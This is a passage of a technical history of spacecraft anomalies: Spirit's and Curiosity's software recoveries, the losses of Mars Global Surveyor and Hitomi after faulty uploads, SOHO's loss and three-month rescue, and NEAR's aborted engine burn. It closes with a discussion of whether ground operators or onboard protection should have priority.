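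New software in April 2004 removed the old directory entries at startup and limited how long the shutdown software would wait. It also let the rover put itself into crippled mode after repeated restarts, which only operators on the ground could do in January. The engineers decided against the most direct correction, a fixed limit on the map's memory. The change was simple, but it might have exposed untested behaviour when that memory ran out, and thorough tests would have used up time on a rover with a limited life. Operators instead agreed to stop all science and engineering activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

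### Keeping a version that works

Spirit's two software copies were of little use against a fault in its data but a good defence against a bad update. Each copy, or image, contained the flight software and a boot loader, a small program that chose which image to start. If the chosen software failed to start, the boot loader tried the next one. A relay determined which image came first when the main electronics were switched on. Operators could set the relay by command, and it held its position without power.

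Greco and Snyder report that the rover's two software images held different versions for most of the surface mission, so operators could install new software in one and keep the older version in the other. During an update, the rover checked both existing images for corruption, assembled the new one in working memory and saved it, stopping if any step failed. The team then confirmed the result, set the relay if necessary and commanded a full shutdown. The rover woke 15 minutes later running the new software. Automating the intermediate checks saved a cycle of at least 30 minutes for each one, but the operators still decided whether to start using the new version.

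This kind of automatic reversion depends on which failures the boot loader can detect. It can reject software that does not start, but it would accept a program that starts properly and then points an antenna the wrong way. Someone on the ground or a separate monitor has to detect that kind of error.

An update can also damage both replaceable images or leave them with the same flaw, so designers often add a protected boot image that ordinary update commands cannot overwrite. It may be a complete old version of the software or, like the emergency instructions in Magellan's read-only memory, just enough to keep the craft safe and accept repairs. Because the protection also preserves any mistakes in the image, engineers usually keep it simple and test it heavily before launch.

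A small satellite that flew experiments in 2025 and 2026 had a similar fallback for its experimental computer, which was separate from the computer that ran the satellite. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of the experimental computer's file system at launch. A separate microcontroller could trigger a return to this snapshot through a direct electrical connection. As with Spirit's crippled mode, the trigger did not depend on the software that might need replacing. But restoring the snapshot would discard any later changes, including useful ones.

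The team kept changing the experiment's code while the satellite was in orbit. In January 2026 they were trying to keep the satellite pointed at the Moon using a thermal camera, but a wrong setting made it turn twice as far as it should. They applied a patch for the 9 January run. For the next day's run, they corrected the setting and added a filter to smooth the pointing commands. The filter proved counterproductive, so they switched it off for the 26 January run. Switching off only the filter let them keep the other improvements, which they would have lost by returning to the launch snapshot.

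### Curiosity changes computers

Curiosity, which landed on Mars in 2012, has two complete main computers, the A-side and the B-side. On 27 February 2013, errors in the A-side's flash memory caused several programs to hang. As on Spirit, the computer could not shut down, which it had to do before the rover recharged its batteries. Unlike Spirit, which had restarted too often, Curiosity did not restart at all. Its watchdog timers should have forced a restart, but something kept resetting them despite the hung programs. According to *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, a NASA lessons-learned account, the rover could have run out of power within three to six days, possibly ending the mission.

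The operators switched to the B-side within 16 hours of the first error message, using a hardware command that bypassed the flight software. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) reports that the switch put the rover into safe mode, as expected. Spaceflight Now quoted project manager Richard Cook as saying the aim was to reach a "pristine version of the software running on a pristine set of hardware".

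Switching computers is quicker than repairing the failed one, but it leaves no working backup. The B-side ran the same software and had the same kind of flash memory, so it might have developed the same problem. The team had 35 days to restore a backup before Mars passed behind the Sun and operators could not send commands for 25 sols. They could diagnose the A-side because it could report its condition without running its flight software. They traced the fault to a single chip and isolated that part of the flash, much as the Voyager team later moved code off a failed chip. The A-side then restarted with half its former file storage, and new software added a watchdog that limits how long the computer can stay on.

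The team has needed both computers since. In 2019, the operators moved back to the B-side after the A-side had two memory-related restarts in three weeks (JPL, *Curiosity Resumes Operations After Switching Computers*, 2019). When one of the two computers lost the use of its main flash memory, engineers rebuilt its file system on another chip with 1.5% of the capacity. *R-Hope* (Peper, Byrne and Holloway, 2021) calls the result a "lifeboat" for use if the primary computer has problems.

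Letting the onboard controller switch computers by itself saves time but can also cause interruptions. A few months into its mission, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter began switching unexpectedly to its spare computer and entering safe mode. NASA's *MRO Spaceflight Computer Side Swap Anomalies* traces this to a mismatch between the spacecraft's design and a known limitation of one of its chips.

### What a restored computer cannot bring back

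Spirit's software was working normally again by sol 33, but the rover had lost most of its science time over 15 sols, a sixth of its planned mission. The team used some of that period to check instruments and take pictures. Spirit could recharge its batteries, but this required sunlight and more time. On sol 31 the operators shut the rover down early to let its batteries fill, because erasing the flash would keep it awake for nine hours the next day.

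Software recovery also leaves the machinery where it was. Spaceflight Now's *Photo received from recovering Spirit rover* reports that a week after the trouble began, Spirit's arm was still resting on a rock called Adirondack, which it had not yet ground as planned. The rover was parked, so this did no harm. If the computer had failed during a drive, a restart would not have returned the rover to its starting point. Similarly, the satellite that Lupu and colleagues flew had already made its wrong turns towards the Moon by the time they corrected the setting. It has no propulsion and turned using internal wheels, so the mistake wasted observing time and electricity but no propellant.

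A restart can leave the software with less accurate information about the machine than it had before. Spirit's high-gain antenna still worked, but the software no longer had the antenna's correct position. The operators could not use the antenna again until sol 25, when they recalibrated its position sensors.

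## Mars Global Surveyor and Hitomi: faulty uploads that onboard protection turned into losses

Unlike the operators of Spirit and Curiosity, who knew that something was wrong and had to find a fix, the operators of the orbiter Mars Global Surveyor and the Japanese observatory Hitomi did not know that anything was wrong. They had uploaded wrong settings, which sat unused in each spacecraft's memory for weeks or months. Another upload could have restored the right values at any time in that period. Once the onboard protection used the wrong values, each spacecraft was beyond recovery within hours.

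Signal delay had little to do with either loss. A signal takes less than an hour to travel to Mars and back, and Hitomi orbited only 575 km above the ground.

### A correction sent to the wrong addresses

NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor in 1996, and it worked at Mars four times as long as planned. Lockheed Martin operated it from Denver for JPL. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the spacecraft's loss to a routine update 14 months earlier.

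The orbiter had two redundant control systems, and the operators were supposed to keep the same parameters in both. One parameter set the direction of the high-gain antenna in contingency mode, the orbiter's version of safe mode. In September 2005 the operators updated this parameter on the two systems at different times and entered it with slightly different precision. The difference was far too small to affect the pointing, but the team noticed it in a later readout of the full memory and decided to make the two values match.

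In June 2006 the team sent the correction as a direct memory command, which writes data to a numbered address in the computer's memory. They specified the wrong addresses, so the data corrupted two parameters. One error disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn. The other changed the antenna's direction in contingency mode, the setting the team was trying to correct.

The board's chair, Dolly Perkins, said in Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure* that procedures did not require the operators to double-check the upload or test its effect on the spacecraft, and that nothing obvious between June and November would have led anyone to discover the mistake. The antenna setting had no effect while the orbiter was working normally, and the missing limits had no effect until an array was commanded to turn too far. In January 2007 McNamee, a JPL official,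 said that the arrays had hit a hard stop "as the geometry evolved", according to SpaceNews. This suggests that earlier array commands had stayed within the safe range only because of where the Sun happened to be.

### Ten hours in the wrong attitude

On 2 November 2006 the operators sent routine commands to turn the arrays away from the Sun to control their temperature. One array drove against its hard stop, the physical end of its travel. Fault protection treated this as a jammed joint, switched to the backup drive controller and put the orbiter into contingency mode.

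The operators saw numerous alarms at the start of a scheduled 13-minute contact, but the telemetry also showed the array turning freely on the backup hardware. According to NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the last transmission indicated that the orbiter had stabilised. The team called in engineers to work on what looked like a fault the spacecraft had already handled. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers detected no signal.

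In contingency mode, the orbiter's attitude exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery too early on every orbit. The other battery kept charging but could not power the whole spacecraft alone. Both were probably empty within ten to twelve hours, or five to six orbits. It would have been sensible to stop using the drive if it had jammed and to stop charging the battery if it had been overcharged, but neither had happened.

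Ten hours is enough for several exchanges with Mars, even at its farthest. But the second wrong parameter made the high-gain antenna point away from Earth when the orbiter was correctly oriented to communicate. The operators could not see the battery's temperature or charge, so they had no reason to order a different attitude. None of the several commands they sent restored contact. If the June upload had disabled only the array limits, they might have seen the battery heating up and turned the spacecraft in time.

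Radio science equipment at the Deep Space Network, running on a preset schedule, recorded signals from the orbiter hours after the first alarms. The signals were too weak for the main receivers, and the team discovered the recording only during the following week, long after the batteries had died. NASA ended the recovery effort on 28 January 2007.

### Minus signs in Hitomi's thruster settings

The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) launched Hitomi on 17 February 2016 to observe black holes and galaxy clusters in X-rays. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts the satellite's cost at $273 million. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations.

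Once in orbit, Hitomi extended a long structure carrying some of its detectors. This changed the satellite's centre of mass and how readily it turned, so the operators had to update the control parameters. On 25 February, JAXA and the company that supported its operations decided to adjust the thruster settings as well, to match the thrusters' actual performance. The pre-launch operations plan did not include this task, and the two organisations did not share details of which parameters would change or how.

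An operator at the company prepared the settings with two software tools. The first produced a table of 24 numbers, some of them negative. The second treated only positive numbers as meaningful, so the operator had to remove the minus signs by hand. The operator had used both tools before, but never for this job, and did not know about that step. Specialists had built the tools for their own development tests and written no manual.

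The company had a simulator that could have checked the new thruster settings. Somebody verbally asked a colleague to run it but did not make clear that the settings needed verification, and nobody verified them. JAXA did not notice the omission and ordered the upload, and an operator sent the settings to Hitomi on 28 February.

JAXA explains the effect with a simplified example of four thrusters. To turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 units of time. Because of the leftover minus signs, the software calculated −100 for thrusters 2 and 4 and zero for thrusters 1 and 3. A fuel-saving step then subtracted the lowest of the four figures from all of them. Normally this removes only firing time that all four thrusters share, which would cancel out. Here, subtracting −100 added 100 to each figure, leaving thrusters 2 and 4 at zero and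 thrusters 1 and 3 at 100, which turns the satellite in the positive direction.

Requests for a positive turn still worked, so the thrusters could push the satellite in only one direction about each axis. If it was already spinning that way, every attempt to brake would speed it up.

### Stopping a rotation that did not exist

The settings did no harm for the next 27 days because Hitomi normally controlled its attitude with reaction wheels, which are heavy spinning wheels inside the satellite. Changing a wheel's speed turns the satellite the opposite way.

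On 26 March at 03:01, Japan time, Hitomi began turning towards a new target. Its contact with the Uchinoura ground station ended at 03:13, about nine minutes before the turn was due to finish. Its next contact was with Maspalomas in Spain, at 05:49. The critical events took place in the more than two and a half hours between these contacts.

Hitomi measured rotation with gyroscopes, which report a slight rotation even when a satellite is still. The control software estimated this error, called the bias, and corrected the estimate using a star tracker, a camera that determines the satellite's orientation from the stars. After each turn, the software reset the calculation so that it would settle quickly, which made the bias estimate jump briefly until star tracker readings brought it back down. At about 04:10 the star tracker locked on and then lost its lock almost at once. The corrections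 stopped while the estimate was high, leaving it at 21.7 degrees an hour.

The software now calculated that Hitomi was rotating when it was not. It used the wheels to counter this supposed rotation, which set the satellite turning at about 21.7 degrees an hour, slower than the hour hand of a clock.

The star tracker was working again by about 04:14 and measured the true attitude. But the software ignored any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree, to protect the satellite from occasional bad readings. The error in that estimate grew at 21.7 degrees an hour, so it passed 1 degree in less than three minutes. If JAXA's reconstructed times are right, the star tracker recovered about a minute too late to correct the estimate.

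The designers had considered two other ways to detect such an error automatically. One was a sun sensor that did not depend on the software's estimate. Its accurate field of view was only 20 degrees, while Hitomi could point up to 30 degrees from its nominal Sun direction during observations, so the sensor might have sent a healthy satellite into safe mode. The project wanted to avoid interruptions, so it used the software's estimate of the Sun's direction instead. The other option was an automatic response when star tracker readings went unused for too long. The project and the companies that designed the system left this to the operators without properly explaining what to do. The operators could see the count of unused readings in the telemetry.

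The designers had therefore given ground operators the authority to correct this fault, assuming that somebody would be watching. But since 17 March, JAXA had used its overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, without monitoring the telemetry. Maspalomas received data from 05:49 to 06:02 and from 07:31 to 07:44, and Mingenew in Australia from 09:52 to 10:04. The data from all three passes contained evidence of a wrong attitude and abnormal temperatures, and the first and third also showed low power. The first data arrived more than four hours before the thrusters fired.

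Hitomi could send data to these stations, but JAXA had sent commands only from Uchinoura since the end of February. An operator who spotted the problem would also have needed an overseas station to transmit a command. One probably could have, since JAXA had commanded the satellite around the clock for the first eleven days.

Meanwhile, the wheels were approaching their momentum limit. Hitomi normally slowed them with magnetic coils that push against Earth's magnetic field, but the software was controlling the coils based on the wrong attitude. During the Mingenew pass, the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum, against a limit of 120. JAXA estimates that they reached the limit between 10:06 and 10:10, two to six minutes after the pass ended.

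The software then switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters, in which Hitomi should have stopped rotating, found the Sun with its sun sensor and waited for commands. With correct settings, this might well have saved it, but the thrusters sped up the spin instead. The solar panels could withstand about 150 degrees a second, some 25,000 times faster than Hitomi's rotation that morning, and parts of the extended structure could withstand only 90. JAXA estimates that Hitomi broke up at about 10:37. Operators received no signal at the next scheduled contact, at 16:40.

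JAXA ended its recovery efforts on 28 April after concluding that both solar panels had broken off. *Hitomi (ASTRO-H) X-ray Astronomy Satellite* records that the month or so of commissioning still produced scientific results and useful information about the instruments.

### An undo with a hidden deadline

In both cases, the operators could have completely rolled back the faulty upload at any time before the spacecraft used the wrong values. After that, restoring the old values could not recharge a battery or reattach a solar panel.

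| | Mars Global Surveyor | Hitomi |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty upload | June 2006 | 28 February 2016 |
| Time before it did harm | about 5 months | 27 days |
| What made it harmful | a routine solar-array command | a switch from wheels to thrusters |
| Time from then until the loss | 10 to 12 hours | about half an hour |
| Contact during that time | one, of 13 minutes | none |

The operators had ample time to undo the uploads but knew of no reason to. The time to decide, *d*, could not begin until someone knew there was a decision to make. When the alarms finally came from Mars Global Surveyor, they pointed to the solar array drive, not the June upload. On Hitomi, the thrusters started firing after the last contact, so nobody on the ground could have seen the problem before the satellite broke up.

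Errors in emergency settings are especially prone to this kind of delay. Operators will usually see an error in a setting the spacecraft uses every day in the next telemetry, while they still remember what they changed. An error in an emergency setting has no effect until something else goes wrong, so until then the upload appears to have succeeded. The emergency may also interrupt contact with the spacecraft.

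The faults were more closely connected on Mars Global Surveyor than on Hitomi. On Mars Global Surveyor, the same upload triggered the emergency and disabled the antenna that the operators needed to deal with it. Hitomi's false rotation was unrelated to its thruster settings. If the operators had noticed and corrected the rotation on 26 March, they would have saved the satellite that day, but the faulty settings would have remained in memory until Hitomi next needed its thrusters.

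### Which precautions would have worked

Reading the memory back after an upload might have saved Mars Global Surveyor, but only if the operators had compared the full memory with a separate record of what it should contain. A readout of only the addresses they had written to would have matched the data they had sent. They had found the 2005 discrepancy through an earlier full readout, so another was feasible, but it would have taken transmission time and careful work by a team that NASA had reduced to save money. On Hitomi, a readback would have falsely reassured the operators, because the memory held exactly the numbers they had intended to send.

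Simulating the settings before the upload would very probably have saved Hitomi. When JAXA simulated them after the loss, the spin accelerated until the solar panels broke. JAXA now tells its projects to use parameters verified before launch wherever possible and to send others only after testing them on a simulator or something comparable. In February 2016, such a test would have taken some hours on a day when the support company was already overworked, or JAXA would have had to postpone the upload. Postponing it seems the smaller risk, because the old settings, though less suited to the extended satellite, had passed checks before launch and did not contain the sign error.

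A simulation could have exposed the faulty upload to Mars Global Surveyor only if engineers had copied the orbiter's memory layout and either driven a solar array to its limit or entered contingency mode. Simulating a normal day would have missed the fault, which also went undetected through five months of normal operations on the real spacecraft.

A second person could have caught either mistake by recalculating the addresses or thruster settings from scratch. Reviewing the finished command file would have been less reliable, because a wrong address looks much like a right one. Hitomi's operators had planned a check by someone else, but they arranged it verbally, and JAXA did not ask for the result before ordering the upload. Requiring a written simulation result before anyone could send new settings would have taken little effort and ensured that the check was done.

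NASA had already tried to reduce command errors. In 1997 Mars Global Surveyor repeated an engine burn by mistake because engineers had installed new ground software a day early, and it did not match the software on board. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1998) concluded that command sequences must be consistent with how the spacecraft's memory is divided. After further errors on this and other missions, JPL reviewed its whole process for sending commands. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) reports that nine recommendations from the review reduced the rate of command errors on later missions. The faulty upload came a little over a year after that report. The 2007 review board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. It called for more thorough reviews of all non-routine changes to stored data, which NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2007) lists among ten key recommendations.

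Making a particular mistake impossible takes less staff time than adding reviews, which continue for as long as a mission lasts. Fuk Li, who managed JPL's Mars programme, told Scientific American that operators of newer spacecraft send higher-level commands and the onboard computer finds the data itself. This would have prevented the wrong addresses in 2006, but not Hitomi's error, in which the right parameters received wrong values. Hitomi's second tool could have rejected negative numbers, since none of the values should have been negative. A programmer could write such a check in minutes, but somebody would have had to think of the error beforehand.

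Delayed activation means storing new settings on board while the old ones remain in force, then switching over with a separate command. A delay alone does not ensure that errors are caught, since Hitomi's faulty settings went unnoticed for 27 days and those on Mars Global Surveyor for five months. A storage area for new values also could not have protected Mars Global Surveyor from a command that wrote directly to the wrong place in memory.

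The delay is useful if the operators use it to run a test. JAXA could have activated the new thruster settings during a contact, fired the thrusters briefly in both directions about each axis and restored the old settings as soon as the satellite turned the wrong way. The test would have used a little propellant and part of a ground station pass, and the operators would have had to be ready to stop the spin. A similar test on Mars Global Surveyor would have been more dangerous because deliberately entering contingency mode would have exposed the battery to sunlight and turned the antenna away from Earth. The operators would have needed a stored command to bring the orbiter out of that mode after a fixed time.

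Better onboard protection could have saved both spacecraft even if no one had found the faulty upload. The NASA board recommended that missions check whether their contingency attitudes could overheat equipment. If Mars Global Surveyor had kept its battery out of the Sun, the operators would still have lost the high-gain antenna, but they would have had more than ten hours to work on the problem.

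According to JAXA, a sun sensor with a wider view could have detected Hitomi's drift and triggered a safe mode that used the reaction wheels. That would have reset the false bias and kept the wheels below their limit, so the satellite would not have turned to its thrusters. JAXA now requires projects to judge attitude faults with independent measurements, such as sun sensor output or solar panel power, when star tracker data is unavailable. This will occasionally trigger an unnecessary safe mode, which Hitomi's designers were trying to avoid. Each one would have taken some observing time from the planned three-year mission while operators restored normal operations.

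## SOHO and NEAR in 1998: an override by the ground and an abort by the spacecraft

In June 1998 the operators of SOHO, a solar observatory, switched off a working sensor that they believed had failed, and lost the spacecraft within an hour. In December the asteroid probe NEAR shut down its main engine a fraction of a second into a 15-minute burn, then used 29 kg of fuel in attempts to steady itself. People on the ground had written faulty command sequences for both spacecraft. SOHO's onboard protection detected the consequences, but the operators overrode it. On NEAR, the onboard protection itself carried out the faulty sequence, and contact was lost before the operators could intervene.

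### A safe mode without its gyroscope

The European Space Agency (ESA) and NASA launched SOHO in December 1995. It observes the Sun from a point about 1.5 million km from Earth, so a signal takes only five seconds to reach it. The agencies' joint investigation board concluded that nothing on the spacecraft had malfunctioned and that errors on the ground led to the loss (NASA/ESA, 1998).

SOHO had a safe mode, called Emergency Sun Reacquisition, that used thrusters to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. It ran on hard-wired electronics that did not depend on the main attitude computer. The spacecraft had three gyroscopes to measure its roll about the line to the Sun, and it needed them only when it fired its thrusters. Gyro A measured the roll rate in safe mode, Gyro B fed a detector that triggered safe mode if the spacecraft rolled too fast, and Gyro C normally fed the main attitude computer.

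Gyroscopes wear out, so in early 1997 the operations team changed its command sequences to run the gyroscopes less. One modified sequence could stop Gyro A. Any sequence that did this also had to enable an onboard function that would restart the gyroscope if SOHO entered safe mode. An engineer from Matra Marconi Space, which had built SOHO, had explained this by e-mail, but the person who modified the sequence left out the command to enable the function. The team did not tell ESA or the manufacturer what the modified sequence now did. It also kept the sequence's old name, so anyone reading a list of the day's sequences would not have known that this one stopped a gyroscope.

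The changes had been tested on a simulator separately but never all together, according to NASA Safety Center's *The Million-Mile Rescue* (2013). The omission had no effect for 16 months because nobody used the new option until 24 June 1998. Hitomi's thruster settings later went unused for 27 days in a similar way.

### Three safe modes in five and a half hours

That day, the operators calibrated the gyroscopes and then used the thrusters to hold SOHO steady while they reset the speeds of its reaction wheels. The calibration stopped Gyro A, and the wheel reset left Gyro B on a sensitive setting that made the roll appear 20 times faster than it was. At 23:16 Universal Time, this false reading put SOHO into safe mode. The operators found and corrected Gyro B's setting but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped.

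To bring SOHO out of safe mode, the operators first had to hand control to the attitude computer, which in this configuration took its roll measurements from Gyro A. As on Hitomi, the computer corrected for the gyroscope's bias, here by subtracting a stored value of about 0.6 degrees an hour. The stopped gyroscope read exactly zero, so after the subtraction the computer calculated that SOHO was slowly rolling. About a quarter of an hour later, it fired the thrusters to compensate. This made SOHO actually roll, but Gyro A still read zero, so the firing continued. Gyro B measured the real roll, and after 44 seconds, at 02:35 on 25 June, its detector put SOHO back into safe mode.

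This second response was correct. SOHO still pointed at the Sun and had enough power, but it now depended on Gyro A, which was stopped, to control its roll. The operators saw that Gyro A showed no roll while Gyro B showed a varying one. They decided that Gyro B was faulty, switched it off at 03:53 and left the roll detector disabled.

They then repeated the recovery with Gyro A still stopped. The thrusters began to spin SOHO up again at about 04:35, and this time nothing on board responded to the roll. The next safeguard acted only when SOHO pointed more than 5 degrees away from the Sun. By the time it triggered safe mode, nearly four minutes later, the spacecraft was spinning at about 7 degrees a second (Vandenbussche, *SOHO's Recovery*), far faster than safe mode could control. SOHO's signal stopped at 04:43.

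Each mistake on the ground had removed a protection that a later response depended on. Safe mode had no roll measurement because the command sequence had stopped Gyro A. Gyro B could still detect the resulting spin early, as it had at 02:35, until the operators switched it off. After that, safe mode could begin only when the spin was too fast for it to correct.

### Forty-eight hours that the operators did not use

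SOHO's designers had intended its safe mode to last at least 48 hours so that engineers could understand a problem before they acted. The operators started the first recovery about two hours after SOHO entered safe mode, and the second after 46 minutes. Signals took five seconds, so almost all of the delay in any remedy was *d*, the time to decide. The operators could have taken much longer to decide at little risk.

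According to the board, the team could have prevented the loss at any time during the emergency by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. Their script required this check. It also required them to examine the last three sets of readings from before each safe mode, which SOHO stored for this purpose. The old control centre could not display these readings conveniently, a problem reported in 1994. A new control centre could, but it was still being tested, and the team had moved back to the old one after the first safe mode.

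Standard procedure also required senior managers and engineers to hold a formal review before anyone declared that a key component had failed. The manufacturer's engineer and the flight operations manager made that decision about Gyro B without a formal review.

The board attributed much of the haste to an overambitious plan for 24 to 29 June. Tasks previously done in separate 12-hour day shifts now followed each other continuously, with no spare time or extra staff. When SOHO entered safe mode for the second time, the manufacturer's engineer was trying to explain why two simulations of a later manoeuvre disagreed and also handling a scientist's request about an instrument.

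The operators had taken a similar shortcut in March, when a hurried recovery from one safe mode led to another. According to NASA's event log, SOHO returned to normal about a day later. The board thought this outcome had given the team a false sense of confidence.

Formal authority over SOHO was divided between ESA, which owned the spacecraft and was responsible for its safety, and NASA, which ran the operations through a contractor. ESA's on-site support was usually one manager and the manufacturer's engineer. The NASA official who oversaw the operations spent less than a tenth of their time on SOHO, and the post had changed hands three weeks before the loss. The board found that nobody clearly led the response to emergencies and that no manager put the spacecraft's safety ahead of its scientific output. It told the agencies to define who may decide to depart from a procedure during an operation,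 and to have extra staff available for emergencies.

### Waiting for sunlight to reach the panels

Simulations suggested that SOHO would settle into a spin with its solar panels edge-on to the Sun. The spin axis would keep pointing the same way while SOHO moved around the Sun by about a degree a day, so the panels would gradually receive more light. After about 90 days they would face the Sun for half of each rotation. SOHO would stay near its proper orbit until mid-November and then begin to drift away. The operators therefore had a few months to attempt a rescue, but could do nothing to bring the sunlight back sooner.

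The operators sent commands to SOHO for at least 12 hours a day. On 23 July the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted a radar signal, and a NASA antenna in California picked up the echo, which confirmed SOHO's position and showed that it was turning about once a minute. On 3 August the operators detected short bursts of its carrier signal. They still could not decode any data, so they tried to charge a battery. The battery was so depleted that the charger would not stay on by itself, and on 8 August they had to repeat the "on" command for ten hours before they could receive SOHO's first readings.

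At least 48 kg of the roughly 200 kg of hydrazine propellant had frozen. The operators had to heat the tank for 275 hours, with interruptions to recharge the batteries, before they could start thawing the pipes. On 16 September they used the thrusters to slow the spin and then commanded safe mode to turn SOHO towards the Sun. They controlled the roll from the ground. SOHO resumed normal operation on 25 September, three months after the loss.

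All 12 of SOHO's instruments worked again after enduring temperatures from about −120°C to 100°C, but two of its gyroscopes had failed. NASA's *The SOHO Recovery* therefore overstates the outcome when it describes the mission as "completely recovered". ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) warned that the lack of a spare gyroscope made recovery from future faults riskier.

The last gyroscope failed on 21 December. SOHO then had to use thrusters to hold its attitude, which disturbed its orbit so much that weekly corrections used an average of 7 kg of hydrazine. At that rate, 200 kg would have lasted a little over six months. By 1 February 1999, new software let the spacecraft fly without gyroscopes. As with Voyager 1's relocated code, the engineers had restored a function without repairing the failed hardware.

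### An engine shut down by its own ignition

NEAR, later named NEAR Shoemaker, was a Johns Hopkins APL spacecraft on its way to orbit the asteroid Eros. On 20 December 1998 it was due to make the first of four burns to match the asteroid's speed. When SOHO's last gyroscope failed, NEAR's operators had been without contact for most of a day. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999), APL's review board report, describes what happened.

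NEAR's software was set to stop the burn if accelerometers measured a sideways acceleration above 0.10 metres per second squared, which would suggest that the engine was pushing in the wrong direction. The engineers had set this limit too low, because the engine jolted the spacecraft whenever it ignited, and the jolt on 20 December probably exceeded 0.15. NEAR had experienced a similar jolt during the engine's only previous firing, in July 1997, but nobody had recognised its significance. By December 1998 the spacecraft also carried less propellant, so the same push would have accelerated it more.

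The abort triggered a stored 34-second script to make the spacecraft safe. NEAR had been using its larger thrusters to control its attitude during the burn, and the script should have switched control back to the reaction wheels, but the command to do so was missing. The command had been in the 1997 version of the script, and the board could not establish when or why it had disappeared. Between that version and the burn, operators had moved some older scripts into a new software tool by hand.

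Several people reviewed the commands before the burn, but NEAR's system engineer did not. The team also ran the burn on a simulator that included copies of the flight computers, but only for the case in which nothing went wrong. When engineers later simulated an abort, every run showed the harmful effect of the missing command. The simulator was hard to use and often produced odd results, which discouraged operators from running extra cases.

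### Fifteen attempts to get rid of the spin

After the engine stopped, NEAR had to turn 19 degrees to point its solar panels at the Sun. Because of the missing command, it began the turn with its thrusters and was soon rotating at about 1 degree a second. The script then cut power to the thrusters, as intended, and the wheels took over. They could not slow the rotation quickly enough, so NEAR turned past the Sun.

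The software responded by preparing a momentum dump, in which thrusters fire to take up rotation that the wheels cannot hold. The thrusters first had to warm up for half an hour. Seven minutes in, the warm-up restarted because another error made a wheel at its maximum speed appear to have stopped. By the end of the warm-up, NEAR had probably steadied itself and was facing the Sun. The first dump began about 38 minutes after the abort, and NEAR drifted away from its Sun-facing orientation during it. The thrusters kept their power for a few seconds after the dump ended, and the software, still set to use them for pointing, fired them to turn NEAR back towards the Sun. This set the spacecraft rotating again, and a second dump began.

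To prevent excessive thruster use, one onboard rule switched control to a backup interface unit if a dump lasted more than 300 seconds. The first switch restored the normal settings, including the use of wheels for pointing. NEAR then recovered quickly in simulations but not in flight. The rule switched units five times and then, as designed, stopped intervening. Dumps continued without the time limit, and the longest lasted more than 1,000 seconds.

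The limit on repeats, a common precaution against endless loops, restricted attempts to interrupt the thrusters but not use of the thrusters. APL thinks the spacecraft used most of the fuel after the fifth switch.

NEAR made 15 dumps and fired its thrusters thousands of times. The missing command explains how this began, but the board could not explain why it went on for so long, even after more than 128 simulations. The evidence was poor because NEAR's falling voltage had switched off its data recorder about an hour after the abort and erased the contents. Engineers could reproduce the repeated dumps only by adding an artificial fault, such as gyroscope noise at 7 to 10 times the level measured on the spacecraft. They could not rule out that liquid moving in the half-full tanks had made the problem worse.

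The operators lost NEAR's signal 37 seconds after the abort and did not regain it for 27 hours. NASA's *NEAR Rendezvous Burn Aborted* (1998) shows that on the evening of the burn they were searching for the spacecraft, expecting that it had entered safe mode. They were right, but they could not know what the spacecraft was losing while in that mode.

Despite the distance, the operators could have saved most of the fuel if they had had a working link and made an instant decision. A signal took 20 minutes 42 seconds each way, so a command could have reached NEAR about 41 minutes after the abort, during the first dump. Instead, the last dump ended less than nine hours after the abort, and the operators regained contact about 18 hours after that. They found NEAR facing the Sun with a full battery.

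### Arriving thirteen months late

The operators had prepared for a missed burn by storing commands on board for a second attempt the next day. They would have needed to correct the problem within 24 hours, but the silence lasted longer than that. APL considers it likely that, without the error in the script, NEAR could have used one of its backup burns and entered orbit in January 1999 as planned. The low limit by itself would then have done the mission little harm, since most of the damage came from the spacecraft's attempt to make itself safe.

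NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December and took more than 1,000 pictures, using a sequence the team had prepared for this possibility. On 3 January it made a 24-minute burn to compensate for the missed one and catch up with the asteroid, which had overtaken it. NEAR reached Eros on 14 February 2000, 13 months late. It could arrive this late because it and Eros were travelling around the Sun at similar speeds. A probe that misses its braking burn at a planet usually passes much too fast to come back.

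The 29 kg of lost fuel could have changed NEAR's speed by about 96 metres a second. After the make-up burn, the spacecraft had about a third of the fuel that a successful first burn would have left, enough for the original mission but with little or no margin. Thruster residue had also contaminated the camera's optics, and image processing could only partly correct for this. *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* (Santo, 2002) reports that NEAR still spent a year in orbit and returned unprecedented data.

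### Whose decision should have prevailed

SOHO's loss supports giving priority to onboard protection. The operators were wrong about Gyro B, whose readings were correct, and if the spacecraft had prevented them from disabling the roll detector, it would probably have stopped the second spin as quickly as the first. But if a gyroscope really did fail, a permanent lock could let its false readings keep sending the spacecraft into safe mode. The first safe mode on 24 June was a false alarm. Broader restrictions on the operators would also have made the rescue harder, because the recovery team had to command individual chargers and heaters and change the onboard software to use the scarce sunlight better.

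A safer design would have left the operators their full authority but made them slower to use it. For example, the control room's software could have held the command to leave safe mode until a second person confirmed that Gyro A was spinning. The written procedures already required that check, but nothing enforced it. Enforcing it would have taken some observing time, but SOHO had plenty to spare.

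The authority to stop NEAR's engine had to be on board, because the whole 15-minute burn would have ended before the first data reached Earth. Engineers recognised within two days that the spacecraft had stopped a healthy engine, which seems to support giving priority to the ground, but they could not have made that judgement during the burn. If the engine really had been pushing sideways, NEAR would have used much of its fuel going the wrong way without an onboard abort. The ground team's role was to choose the limit and write the script beforehand, and it made mistakes in both.

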